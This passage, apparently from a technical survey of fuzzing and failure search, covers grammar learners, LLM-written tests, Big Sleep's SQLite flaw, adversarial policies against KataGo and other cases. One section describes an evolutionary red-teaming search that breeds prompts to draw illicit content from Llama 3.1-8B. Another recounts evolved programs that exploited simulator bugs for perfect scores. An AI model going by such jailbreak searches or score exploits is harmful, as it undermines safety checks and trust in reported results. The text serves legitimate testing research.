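Coverage figures are more dependable for managing a search than for certifying the system being tested. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues discuss stopping a search when the rate of discovery drops below a threshold, such as ten new branches of code per 15 minutes. This spares testers weeks of searching that would add almost nothing.

The quality of the estimate affects how much testing time it can save. In Lee and Böhme's test of SQLite without coverage feedback, the actual chance of reaching new code fell to one in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The grouped estimate reached that level about 20 minutes later. The ordinary Good–Turing estimate had not reached it when the 24-hour run ended.

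Testers can also use these figures to compare searches of the same program if they define a behaviour the same way for each. Comparing the number of behaviours found is safer than comparing the estimated percentages, because each percentage is relative to what that search can reach. When testing a calculator, a search that leaves out division might find 99% of the behaviours it can reach while a search that includes division has found 90% of its own, even though the second has covered more of the program.

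Lee and Böhme suggest that when a search stops producing discoveries, resources should move to a new search with different seeds or settings, or to another method of testing. A tester who changes the generator, for example by adding the calculator's missing division rule, has to restart the count of clean inputs from zero.

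## When learning or a language model supplies the choices

A tester can add the calculator's missing division rule only after noticing that it is missing. Several kinds of tool do not rely on the tester's memory. Some learn a grammar from the target program or from samples, some use data to learn which inputs are similar, and some have a language model write the inputs or the harness. The results then depend on other things, such as the samples or the model's training data.

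### Learning a grammar by running the program

*Synthesizing Program Input Grammars* (Bastani, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) introduced GLADE, which needs a few valid inputs and a program to run. GLADE counts an input as valid if the program prints no error message. It starts from a grammar that produces only the initial inputs, proposes a broader one, and keeps it if the program accepts a handful of test strings.

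Bastani and colleagues show how GLADE learns a grammar for a small XML-like language from one nine-character sample, `<a>hi</a>`. GLADE tries `<a></a>` and `<a>hihi</a>`, and the program accepts both, so GLADE infers that "hi" can occur any number of times. The program rejects `<a>hi</a></a>`, so the closing tag cannot repeat on its own. GLADE then finds that h and i can each appear alone, and that any other letter can replace them. The program also accepts a tagged block in place of the letters, so GLADE makes the rule recursive, which lets tags nest to any depth. GLADE has then recovered the whole language.

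Given the sample 7+2, GLADE would replace the plus sign with other characters, and the calculator would accept 7/2. The learned grammar would then include division, although no sample did. But GLADE would probably not find a square-root function written "sqrt", because replacing one character at a time never produces the four letters together.

A learned grammar describes what a program accepts, which may differ from what the official standard requires. This helps with parsers that depart from their standard, such as the JSON parsers discussed earlier. But the learner discards whatever the program rejects, so its generator will seldom test the code that handles bad input. A learner that treats crashes as rejections could also exclude the inputs that trigger the fault it ought to find. For example, if the only sample input for the calculator were 7+0, the learner would test division with 7/0,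 the calculator would crash, and the learner would leave division out of the grammar.

### What the 2022 replication found

Researchers score a learned grammar by its precision, the share of the strings it produces that the program accepts, and its recall, the share of valid test inputs that it covers. A grammar that produces only the samples it was learned from has perfect precision and almost no recall, while one that produces every possible string has perfect recall and almost no precision. The F1 score combines precision *p* and recall *r* as 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), which is high only if both are high. Low precision wastes tests, but low recall is worse for a failure search because it puts whole groups of valid inputs out of reach.

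Bastani and colleagues wrote grammars for web addresses, search patterns, Lisp and XML, and gave GLADE 50 samples from each. They reported F1 scores close to 1 for all four.

In *Synthesizing Input Grammars*, a replication study, Bendrissou, Gopinath and Zeller (2022) took about six person-months to rebuild GLADE from its published description. Their version had trouble learning even simple grammars, and its F1 scores were much lower than those first reported. The abstract calls the original scores "overly optimistic" and adds that some were based on the wrong language. For several real languages, GLADE produced grammars that took up megabytes because they mostly listed inputs instead of describing their structure.

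Bendrissou and colleagues described these huge grammars as "OK for a fuzzer; bad for a grammar miner". A fuzzer can recombine the listed pieces, but the inputs it generates will stay close to the samples, so the tester again depends on a good seed corpus.

Bendrissou and colleagues at first assumed that their rebuilt version of GLADE performed badly because they had made mistakes in rebuilding it. Independent results then suggested that GLADE itself performed badly. In *Learning Highly Recursive Input Grammars*, Kulkarni, Lemieux and Sen (2021) ran GLADE and their own learner, Arvada, on the same samples. Arvada's recall was on average 4.98 times GLADE's, and its precision was 0.96 times GLADE's. Recall cannot exceed 1, so GLADE must have missed large parts of some of the languages tested.

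### Scores that depend on the test inputs

In *Toward Inferring Accurate Context-free Grammars for Big Languages in a Black-box Setting*, Arefin, Arefin and colleagues (2026) found duplicates in 17 of the 18 test sets released with the replication. In the set for a simple language of integers, 515 of the 1,000 test inputs were the single character 0, so a grammar that produced only 0 would score 51.5% for recall. Such duplicates are more likely to raise a weak grammar's score than to lower it, so they do little to support GLADE's original scores.

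Precision also depends on how testers draw the samples. The developers of CRUCIO, a more recent learner, reported high scores for large programming languages. They measured precision by taking a valid program, regenerating one part of it and checking the result, so most of the program was correct from the start. According to Arefin and colleagues, 65% of CRUCIO's C programs were valid by this test, but only 2% were valid when the grammar had to produce the whole program.

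Because even a fair random sample may consist mostly of short inputs, Bettscheider and Zeller (2026), in *How Good are Input Grammar Miners?*, checked how many combinations of grammar elements a learned grammar gets right at increasing depth. For Tiny-C, a much smaller version of C, the grammar learned by Arvada had a precision of 75% for single elements and 46% for chains of five. When generating deeply nested programs, which people are least likely to have tried by hand, a fuzzer using that grammar would waste most of its effort.

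Arefin and colleagues tested their own learner, XVADA, on 17 languages. Its average F1 score was 88% on ten small languages and 47% on seven large ones, where the best earlier tool averaged 12%. The average for the large languages conceals a wide spread:

| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid (web page templates) | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Java | 84% | 62% | 71% |
| Rust | 56% | 60% | 58% |
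| Lua | 50% | 30% | 37% |
| C | 23% | 26% | 24% |
| MySQL | 78% | 12% | 21% |
| C++ | 50% | 11% | 18% |

The learned C grammar misses about three-quarters of the valid test programs, and about three-quarters of what it produces is invalid, so it can't yet replace a carefully handwritten grammar. Most of what the learned MySQL grammar produces is valid, so a tester watching the output would see little wrong, but the grammar covers only 12% of the valid test queries.

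The bugs XVADA helped to find were all in Python Liquid, a program that processes Liquid templates. XVADA learns a grammar by running the program on many odd inputs, and this exposed a denial-of-service flaw. An ordinary grammar fuzzer then used the learned grammar to find five more bugs, which the developers fixed. Liquid is the large language that XVADA learned best, so these bugs don't show how useful its grammars for C or MySQL would be.

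XVADA can also learn that a feature is optional when every sample includes it, which earlier learners missed. For example, if every sample Java program declares a superclass, Arvada never learns that the declaration is optional. XVADA deletes parts of its samples and keeps a shortened version if the parser accepts programs built from it. However, deletion can't add a kind of statement that no sample contains.

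### Learning with no samples at all

*Sample-Free Learning of Input Grammars for Comprehensive Software Fuzzing* (Gopinath, Mathis and colleagues, 2018) presents Pygmalion, a tool that avoids the bias of samples by watching the parser. Pygmalion starts with an empty input. If the target is a calculator, it rejects the empty input, so Pygmalion tries a random letter, say A. Before rejecting the letter, the calculator checks whether it is a digit, an opening bracket, or a plus or minus sign. Pygmalion picks one of these, say the digit 1, which the calculator accepts. Pygmalion then tries 1B. The calculator compares the B with digits and the four arithmetic signs, and Pygmalion can pick from those.

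In this way Pygmalion collects a set of inputs that together satisfy the parser's checks. It tracks which function handles each piece of an input and turns the calls between functions into grammar rules. The division rule that the tester forgot would appear without an example, because the calculator has to check for a division sign in order to divide.

Gopinath and colleagues tested Pygmalion on three Python parsers, for JSON, web addresses and arithmetic. Between 73% and 78% of the inputs generated from the learned grammars were valid. The generated inputs covered almost exactly as much of the code for valid inputs as KLEE, an established tool that analyses a program's conditions mathematically, and more than AFL in the same time.

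Pygmalion's coverage differed from KLEE's only in that its grammar never produced a web address with a query, the ending that begins with a question mark. This happened because the parser accepted any text after the host name and had no special check for a question mark. Pygmalion learns the distinctions that a parser makes, so it can't learn one that the parser should make but doesn't. Many bugs are missing checks of this kind. The libwebp decoder, for example, never compared the size of its tables with the memory available.

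Stalagmite (Bettscheider and Zeller, 2025, *Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing*) also needs no sample inputs, but it analyses the possible paths through a C parser without needing a concrete input for each. It reached precision and recall of 99–100% on languages such as JSON and Tiny-C. From one JSON parser it recovered a rule that permits `{true: infinity,}`, which breaks the JSON standard in three ways. A grammar learned from ordinary JSON files would very probably lack that rule.

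Stalagmite's accuracy depends on the parser having one function for each element of the grammar. Bettscheider and Zeller say that compilers and binary formats containing lengths, offsets or checksums are well beyond their implementation. The usual kind of grammar cannot express the rule that a number at the start of a block must equal the block's length. *How Good are Input Grammar Miners?* found that tools that analyse code are more stable than Arvada at greater depth, though they can still fail on complex parsers.

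### Descriptors that nobody named

Learning can also replace an archive's hand-chosen axes. AURORA, a quality-diversity method from robotics, records sensor data about each solution and trains a neural network to compress the data into a few numbers, which serve as the descriptors. It retrains the network as the archive grows. The designer doesn't have to name the axes in advance but still decides what to record. If the calculator's archive recorded only the text of each input, the network would have no data from which to form an axis for memory use. Compression also tends to keep whatever varies most among the recorded solutions, so a rare failure that differs from ordinary inputs in one small detail may be placed beside those inputs in the archive.

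QDHF (Quality Diversity through Human Feedback) learns its descriptors from people's judgements of similarity. People see three solutions and say which of two is more like the third, and the method learns a distance measure that matches their answers. This suits features that people recognise but would struggle to define. It can't capture differences that people don't see. For example, a crash caused by the state of a program's memory may look exactly like one caused by its input.

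Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, replace the grid with species, which are groups of similar prompts. Their search breeds new test prompts from old ones and sorts them into species as it runs. The species determine which prompts are bred together. The designer has to choose a measure of similarity and a rule for forming species instead of a list of attack styles.

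Two measures of similarity between prompts were compared. The first uses MiniLM, a small model that turns each prompt into 384 numbers. The distance between two prompts is (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. With the cut-off at 0.10, two prompts count as similar if *c* is at least 0.8. The second measure uses a model that predicts whether one text implies another, and two prompts count as similar only if each implies the other.

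They also compared two grouping rules. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a group if it is close enough to the group's highest-scoring member. Under the chain rule, a prompt joins if it is close enough to members that have enough neighbours of their own. If A is close to B and B is close to C, the chain rule can therefore group A with C even if they are not close to each other.

Shelar and Desell applied all four combinations to the same 3,139 prompts from earlier runs, with the same cut-off:

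| Similarity measure | Grouping rule | Groups | Prompts left ungrouped | Largest group's share of grouped prompts | Grouped prompts that were off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Leader | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% |
| MiniLM | Chain | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% |
| Mutual implication | Leader | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% |
| Mutual implication | Chain | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% |

The same prompts formed anywhere from 10 to 463 groups, depending on the measure and the grouping rule. So a claim that a search found several hundred kinds of attack would mean little unless it came with both. The judgement of which prompts were off topic is better supported, because Shelar and Desell used the prompts' ancestry and a third language model, and reviewed 1,492 doubtful cases by hand.

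They then ran live searches against Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, with ten runs of 2,000 prompts for each combination, all starting from the same 50 prompts. An OpenAI moderation model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for illicit content. The median score of a run's best 50 prompts was 0.80 with either chain method. With the leader rule, it was 0.69 for MiniLM and 0.63 for mutual implication. Without any grouping, it was 0.60.

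These differences may be due to chance. The 95% interval for the advantage of chains over leaders was −0.113 to 0.215 with MiniLM and −0.004 to 0.315 with mutual implication. Both intervals include zero, and ten runs were too few to settle the question. The best prompts in each run grew more alike as the search went on, whichever method it used.

The number of groups was a poor predictor of success. The chain method with mutual implication shared the highest median score, although it ended with a median of only two groups, one of which held nearly all the grouped prompts. Its best finds were repetitive, with 34 of the 70 ungrouped prompts that scored at least 0.9 associated with a single starting prompt. The chain method with MiniLM had 21 groups whose best prompts scored that high, and they covered 20 topics. Grouping thus seems to have affected the variety of topics more clearly than the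 severity of the answers.

Both measures compare the wording of prompts, and Shelar and Desell note that different wording does not establish that the target will behave differently. In the calculator, 1/0 and 1+0 differ by one character but only 1/0 crashes, while 1/0 and ((8 − 3) × 41)/0 look quite different but crash for the same reason. A measure based on the target's answers might separate failures better. But the score came from a single moderation category, so even with such a measure, a failure of another kind would score nothing and would rarely become a parent.

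### Language models that write tests

A language model can do several of a tester's jobs. Fuzz4All uses one to write and alter the inputs. ELFuzz uses one to rewrite generators and keeps the versions whose inputs reach more code. KernelGPT has a model write the descriptions that syzkaller needs from the source code of Linux drivers. Google has models write harnesses for projects in OSS-Fuzz.

A model probably extends the search's reach most when it writes descriptions and harnesses. These open up code that otherwise gets little or no testing, so even a mediocre harness is an improvement. But if a generated harness calls a function in a way that no real program would, the resulting crash may come from an error in the harness, so somebody has to check it.

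The case for using language models is weaker where people have already written good inputs or generators. In the comparison of compiler fuzzers described earlier, Fuzz4All found far fewer crashes than FeatureFuzz, which gives its language models old bugs to work from, and fewer than a tool that altered programs from GCC's test suite. The generators that AI agents wrote for Java libraries did well on most of them but fell far behind the handwritten generator for BCEL. Having a model write the tests doesn't guarantee a better search, and the results depend heavily on what the model has to work from.

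Bettscheider and Zeller, in their work on Stalagmite, observe that sample inputs collected from public sources, including those condensed by a language model, "tend to be valid, but also common". They don't measure this general observation, but it is plausible, because a model trained to predict text gives high probability to familiar patterns, and inputs that years of testing have missed are likely to be unfamiliar. A tester can ask for unusual inputs, but what the model treats as unusual also comes from its training data.

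### Big Sleep and the SQLite flaw

In 2024 an AI agent called Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that SQLite's existing tests had missed. Big Sleep was a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws. It ran on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro and could browse source code and run programs in a debugger. The Big Sleep team reported the flaw in early October, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in an official release.

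The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the developers' description and the altered lines, and asked it to look for related problems that might still be there, rather than for bugs in general. Project Zero calls this variant analysis. Attackers often find variants of flaws that developers have already patched, so an earlier bug is a sensible place to start. The team chose SQLite because another group had recently found a less serious bug in it with an automated system.

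In the successful run, the agent started from a large change to how SQLite plans queries on virtual tables, whose contents are supplied by code on demand. It suspected that SQLite might mishandle the conditions in such queries, and adapted the test that came with the change. The test failed to run because it needed an extension missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent then searched the code for available virtual tables and chose generate_series, which produces a sequence of numbers.

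A query on that table crashed the program, though the cause was slightly different from the one the agent had been looking for. SQLite identifies each column in a condition by a number, and uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier. The code for generate_series treated −1 like any other column number and subtracted 1 to get a position in an array. The result was −2, so the program would write to memory before the start of the array. In the version the agent tested, a check by SQLite's developers stopped the program at that point. The released version would not have had this check and would have corrupted its own memory, which an attacker could probably have exploited.

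The query that triggers the flaw is a single line that generates a series of numbers with a condition on the row identifier. Project Zero therefore looked into why fuzzing had not found the flaw, and the first obstacles were in the harnesses. OSS-Fuzz's harness for SQLite left out the generate_series extension, so it could not test the faulty code. A second harness contained a version of the function that predated the flaw. A third set-up tested the program that the agent had used, but hardly anyone seemed to run that set-up.

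The team then tried that third set-up themselves. They confirmed that the seed corpus contained the table's name and the word for the row identifier, then ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours, but it did not find the flaw. They also tried making the task easier, for instance by adding the necessary words to AFL's dictionary. They concluded that AFL would find the flaw quickly only if a seed was already very close to the crashing query, because coverage gave little guidance.

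This case combines several limits described earlier. The OSS-Fuzz harness could not find the flaw, just as the calculator's incomplete grammar could not produce division. AFL, when run on the right program, could reach the flaw but was unlikely to, and the feedback did not reward progress towards it. The seeds contained all the necessary words, but AFL had to combine them into a valid query by altering bytes.

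Project Zero acknowledges that AFL is poorly suited to SQL, since most of its altered queries fail in the parser. A grammar-based fuzzer might have done much better. If it chose generate_series in one query out of 100, and independently put a condition on the row identifier in one out of 100, it would combine them about once in 10,000 queries, or every ten seconds on average at a thousand queries a second. The team thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as their agent, though that judgement concerned a model from 2024 and may not hold for later ones. The team also does not report how many of the agent's other runs found nothing, so there is no success rate to compare with the 150 CPU-hours.

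### A wider reach or different assumptions

The SQLite case is consistent with two views of how language models affect a failure search. One is that a model widens the range of inputs the search can reach, because it can write inputs that no earlier generator for the target could produce. The other is that it replaces the designers' assumptions with those of its training data and prompt.

A language model writes text one token at a time, drawing each word or part of a word from a probability distribution. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, the model can produce almost any text up to its length limit. This tells a tester little, because a fuzzer that inserts and overwrites random bytes can do the same. It is more useful to know how likely the model is to write the input that causes a failure. Suppose that input has 20 tokens. If the model gives each correct token a probability of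 one half, it writes the whole input about once in a million attempts. If the probability is one in ten, it does so once in 10^20 attempts.

The main argument for the second reading is that training and prompts determine these probabilities. Big Sleep's prompt pointed to a recent change in the relevant area, and people had filtered the list of changes. The model often used generate_series without first looking up which tables existed, so it evidently knew SQLite well from its training. It might do less well on a private program that nobody has written about.

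The second reading leaves out what the agent did between attempts. When its first test failed, it read the error message, searched the code for another table and wrote a new test. The successful query may have been very improbable when the run began and quite likely by the time the agent wrote it. A fuzzer guided by coverage learns only which code ran, but the agent could use the code itself, so it could make several coordinated changes without a reward for each step. The bug it found was only loosely related to the change in its prompt, so the starting point guided the search but did not restrict it to that change.

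SQLite's developers had already written a check for column numbers outside the permitted range, and that check served as the oracle. They hadn't foreseen the query that would cause this failure. In the terms used for the calculator, Big Sleep found an untried input in a known failure class. This is valuable for security, but it isn't evidence that the agent can recognise a kind of failure that nobody has described.

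More informative experiments would vary the assumptions one at a time. Testers could start the same model from unrelated changes, or from none, and count how many bugs the runs have in common. They could also rename the functions and tables in a well-known program to see how much the model relies on the program having been in its training data. If the bugs found changed greatly with the prompt, that would support the second reading, and testers would need many different prompts for the same reason they need many different seeds.

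## Cases in which a search found what its designers had not expected

In several documented cases, a search found something more surprising than the SQLite flaw that Big Sleep discovered. To compare these cases, it helps to ask what the generator could produce, what its designers expected, what signal exposed the failure, and who recognised it as a new kind of failure.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

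In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

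The adversary could play any legal move, including a pass. It could also run KataGo's neural network on any position to predict KataGo's reply, but it had no access to the network's weights. It played many games against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

An adversary that loses every game learns very little from the results. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version each time the adversary won often enough. They later also increased KataGo's search, measured in visits (roughly the number of positions it examines before each move).

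The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. Under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on, an area doesn't count as a player's territory while enemy stones remain in it. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's area, and KataGo passed instead of removing them. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead.

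Passing too early was an easy fault to find in weaker versions of the Go program KataGo. One version from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to a program that placed stones at random. Once Wang and colleagues stopped it from passing too early, it lost no games to that program.

They applied the same patch to the strongest version, and the first adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training against patched versions, this time using 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The new adversary won in a completely different way:

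| KataGo's visits per move | Patch against early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, and with 10 million it needs more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware.

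The new adversary also beat the unpatched KataGo, so the patch had not created the second weakness. The first search had missed it because an easier way to win was available. The second search found it after the patch removed that easier way, although the set of legal moves stayed the same.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second adversary places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

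David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the network passes information around the ring without detecting when it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same empty points several times and rate the ring as much safer than it is.

People can play this strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the adversary's game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally let a human professional beat any opponent. Other players have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs. The adversary itself loses to amateurs, and after more than 2,300 public games it ranked at about the level of a novice.

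Wang and colleagues expected KataGo to have some weakness, since perfect play is out of reach in such a complex game, but they report that they learned of this one only after training the adversary. Whether it counts as a new failure class depends on how broadly one defines the class. Go programmers already knew that programs occasionally overlook the capture of a very large group. But nobody seems to have known that a player could bring about such a capture in game after game, even though enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019.

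The search needed no description of the weakness, because the rules of Go determine who has won. But a list of wins doesn't show what the wins have in common, so Pelrine had to study the games to identify the ring.

### How later defences fared

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions in which a ring was in danger. By May 2023, the adversary could no longer beat KataGo with moderate search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

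Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks from Wu's programme and two other defences. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to find out whether KataGo's convolutional design was causing the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each:

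| Defended program | How the new adversary won | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer also lost games, so the convolutional design is not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining candidate, because a program that only plays itself may never explore positions that expose its mistakes.

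The only new kind of attack was the gift, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot capture one back because of a rule against repeating an earlier board position. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues had started the adversary that found it from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to use rings. Another adversary started from the same version learned to capture rings anyway (its win rate was the 81% in the table), so an early starting point, like an unusual seed, does not guarantee a different result.

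The defences worked against the attacks KataGo had trained on. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but still lost to newly trained ones. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but training KataGo on some of them did not reliably prepare it for others. A defender who treats "ring attacks" as one failure class may therefore think the class is fixed when only some of the attacks in it are.

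### Evolved solutions that exploited faulty simulators

Unlike the Go researchers, who were looking for failures, researchers in digital evolution have often found them while looking for something else. A digital-evolution program copies candidate solutions, alters the copies at random and keeps those that score best on a fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people who ran them.

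In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on them. Feldt expected progress to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator. Some solutions created a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no stress on the aircraft or the pilot, so these solutions received a perfect score.

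In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. His simulator calculated movement in small time steps, and errors built up when a body part moved very fast. Some creatures unexpectedly evolved to twitch small parts of their bodies rapidly, gaining enough energy from these errors to swim at unrealistic speeds.

A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a program to play the Atari game Q\*bert. The program found a sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the next. The platforms then blinked and the score kept rising to nearly a million points, up from a record of about 24,000. The bug was previously unknown, even to the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version.

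In all three cases, the generator could produce only control settings, body movements or game moves that the designers had allowed. The fault was in the simulator or game that calculated the score. A high score usually means success, so someone had to notice that these scores were too good or that the behaviour looked wrong. An exploit that raised the score only modestly might have looked like ordinary progress.

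Lehman and colleagues also describe a surprise that involved no fault. Researchers used MAP-Elites to find ways for a six-legged robot to walk, with six axes recording how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They assumed that the cell in which no foot touched the ground would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The cell existed only because the designers had let every axis run down to zero.

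These stories show that such surprises happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments that produced nothing unexpected. Exploits that nobody noticed are also missing, and the surprise is self-reported. Lehman and colleagues also warn of a bias in the other direction, because readers who know the explanation may underestimate how surprising a result was. They suggest a survey of how often researchers in the field are surprised.

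### Football mistakes that no axis named

MADRID, the search that inspired Rainbow Teaming, used MAP-Elites to look for starting positions that led to mistakes by TiZero, a program that plays simulated football (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*). TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing system and had beaten earlier programs by a wide margin.

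Each position consists of coordinates for the ball and 20 players, or 42 numbers, which the mutation operator shifts slightly at random. Two of the archive's axes give the ball's location and divide the pitch into 160 areas. The third axis gives the reference team with which the search compares TiZero. The 51 reference teams are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots, so the archive has 8,160 cells.

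The fitness is an estimate of regret, which measures how much better another team could have done than TiZero from the same position. A team gets 1 point if it scores the first goal, −1 if it concedes it, and 0 if neither side scores within a short period. MADRID takes the reference team's points against TiZero and subtracts TiZero's points against a copy of itself. If the reference team scores from a given position, the regret is 1 when neither TiZero nor its copy scores from there, and 2 when TiZero concedes to its copy. The game has random elements, so MADRID averages four attempts.

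With players placed at random, the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was stronger than the reference teams. But in the positions that MADRID found, the reference teams scored against TiZero about 70% of the time.

Samvelyan and colleagues then watched the highest-ranked positions and described 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprinted and struggled to stop an opponent who moved slowly with the ball. In some positions the whole team ran the wrong way and left one attacker without support. The axes recorded only the ball's location and the reference team, not passing, shooting or running speed. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis that includes this work, calls the weaknesses "previously unnoticed".

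These were new findings about TiZero, but most were types of mistake that anyone who watches football would recognise, such as own goals and offside passes. Samvelyan and colleagues don't report how many of the archived positions showed each mistake, and they could have missed mistakes that appeared only in lower-ranked positions.

Regret is a general signal, but it depends on a comparison, so the choice of reference teams also limits what it can reveal. If TiZero and a reference team both miss the same chance, the regret is zero. Most of the reference teams were versions of TiZero and may have shared its habits. The hand-programmed bots exposed some different mistakes. Unlike TiZero, they consistently passed to teammates in better positions, and they often scored where TiZero hesitated before shooting.

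### Testing a processor without the manual

Most personal computers use x86 processors, which run instructions between one and 15 bytes long. A grammar built from the manufacturer's list of instructions could never produce an instruction missing from that list. In *Breaking the x86 ISA*, Domas (2017) instead used a tool called Sandsifter to search the possible byte strings on the processor itself.

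There are 2^120, or about 1.3 × 10^36, strings of 15 bytes. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 billion billion years. Domas reduced the work by using the processor to measure the length of each instruction. He placed the bytes at the edge of a region of memory from which the processor may run code. If the processor needs another byte, it reads past the edge, which causes an error called a page fault. Sandsifter finds the instruction's length by moving the bytes along until this error stops.

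Sandsifter starts with 15 zero bytes. The processor treats the first two as a complete instruction, so Sandsifter increases the last byte of that instruction, giving 00 01, 00 02 and 00 03. At 00 04 the processor needs a third byte, so Sandsifter starts increasing that one. When it has tried every value of a byte without changing the instruction's length, it returns to the byte before.

When part of an instruction is just data, changing one byte at a time saves as many tries as it did with the four-byte comparison. This method assumes that the data's value rarely matters, so it would probably miss an instruction that misbehaved for only one value. Sandsifter can also generate instructions at random, which produces results quickly but misses complex hidden instructions.

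The search found previously unknown instructions and hardware faults. It also found flaws in hypervisors, the programs that let several operating systems share one machine, and bugs in other software.

Domas was looking for hidden processor instructions. His conference slides list some that people had found in earlier processors, so this class of failure was already known, although the particular instructions he found were new. He identified them by checking whether the processor ran instructions missing from the documentation. The documentation therefore helped to identify discoveries without limiting what the generator could write. But running an instruction doesn't reveal its purpose, so a person still has to work out what it does and whether it is dangerous.

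### What these searches have in common

The answers to the four questions are similar across the cases:

| Search | What it could produce | What its designers expected | Signal | Who recognised the find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on KataGo | Any legal moves | Some weakness | A win under the rules of Go | A Go expert on the team |
| Aircraft braking | Pressure settings | Slow progress towards a safe landing | A perfect score, suspiciously early | Feldt |
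| MADRID | Positions of players and the ball | Mistakes in many parts of the pitch | A weaker team doing better | Researchers watching the games |
| Sandsifter | Byte strings | Hidden instructions | An undocumented instruction that runs | Domas |

All four generators worked with basic units such as moves, numbers or bytes, so they could produce failures that their designers had not described. The signals were also general enough to reward or reveal such failures. In every case, a person then had to work out what the search had found.

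None of these searches left the reachable set that its designers had defined. The ring attack uses only legal moves, and the rules of Go cover everything an opponent can do. The calculator's grammar, however, could not produce a division sign, which users could type. A search with a complete set of basic actions can therefore find strategies its designers never imagined, but few real systems define their permitted inputs as clearly as Go does.

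A search can have basic units and a general signal and still miss a failure. KataGo's own training was a search through legal moves that rewarded winning, and it used about seven times as much computing power as the second adversary. It did not correct the ring weakness, probably because KataGo was playing against itself and seldom met a ring under attack. The adversary had the same legal moves, but it trained against a fixed opponent whose mistakes it could exploit. OSS-Fuzz also had basic units and a general signal when it missed the libwebp flaw.

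The successful searches could also build on partial progress. The adversary learned to beat weak versions of KataGo before it faced strong ones, and AFL built a JPEG from "hello" by passing one small check after another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this by comparing MADRID with a version that kept the archive but chose new player positions each time. That version, which could not build on earlier positions, did about as well as MADRID at first but then fell behind.

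Even a search with all these advantages may keep finding the same kind of failure. Every adversary from the nine rounds of training against KataGo captured rings of stones. Each counted as a success because it won games, so a tester who wanted a different kind of failure would have needed to reward something besides winning.
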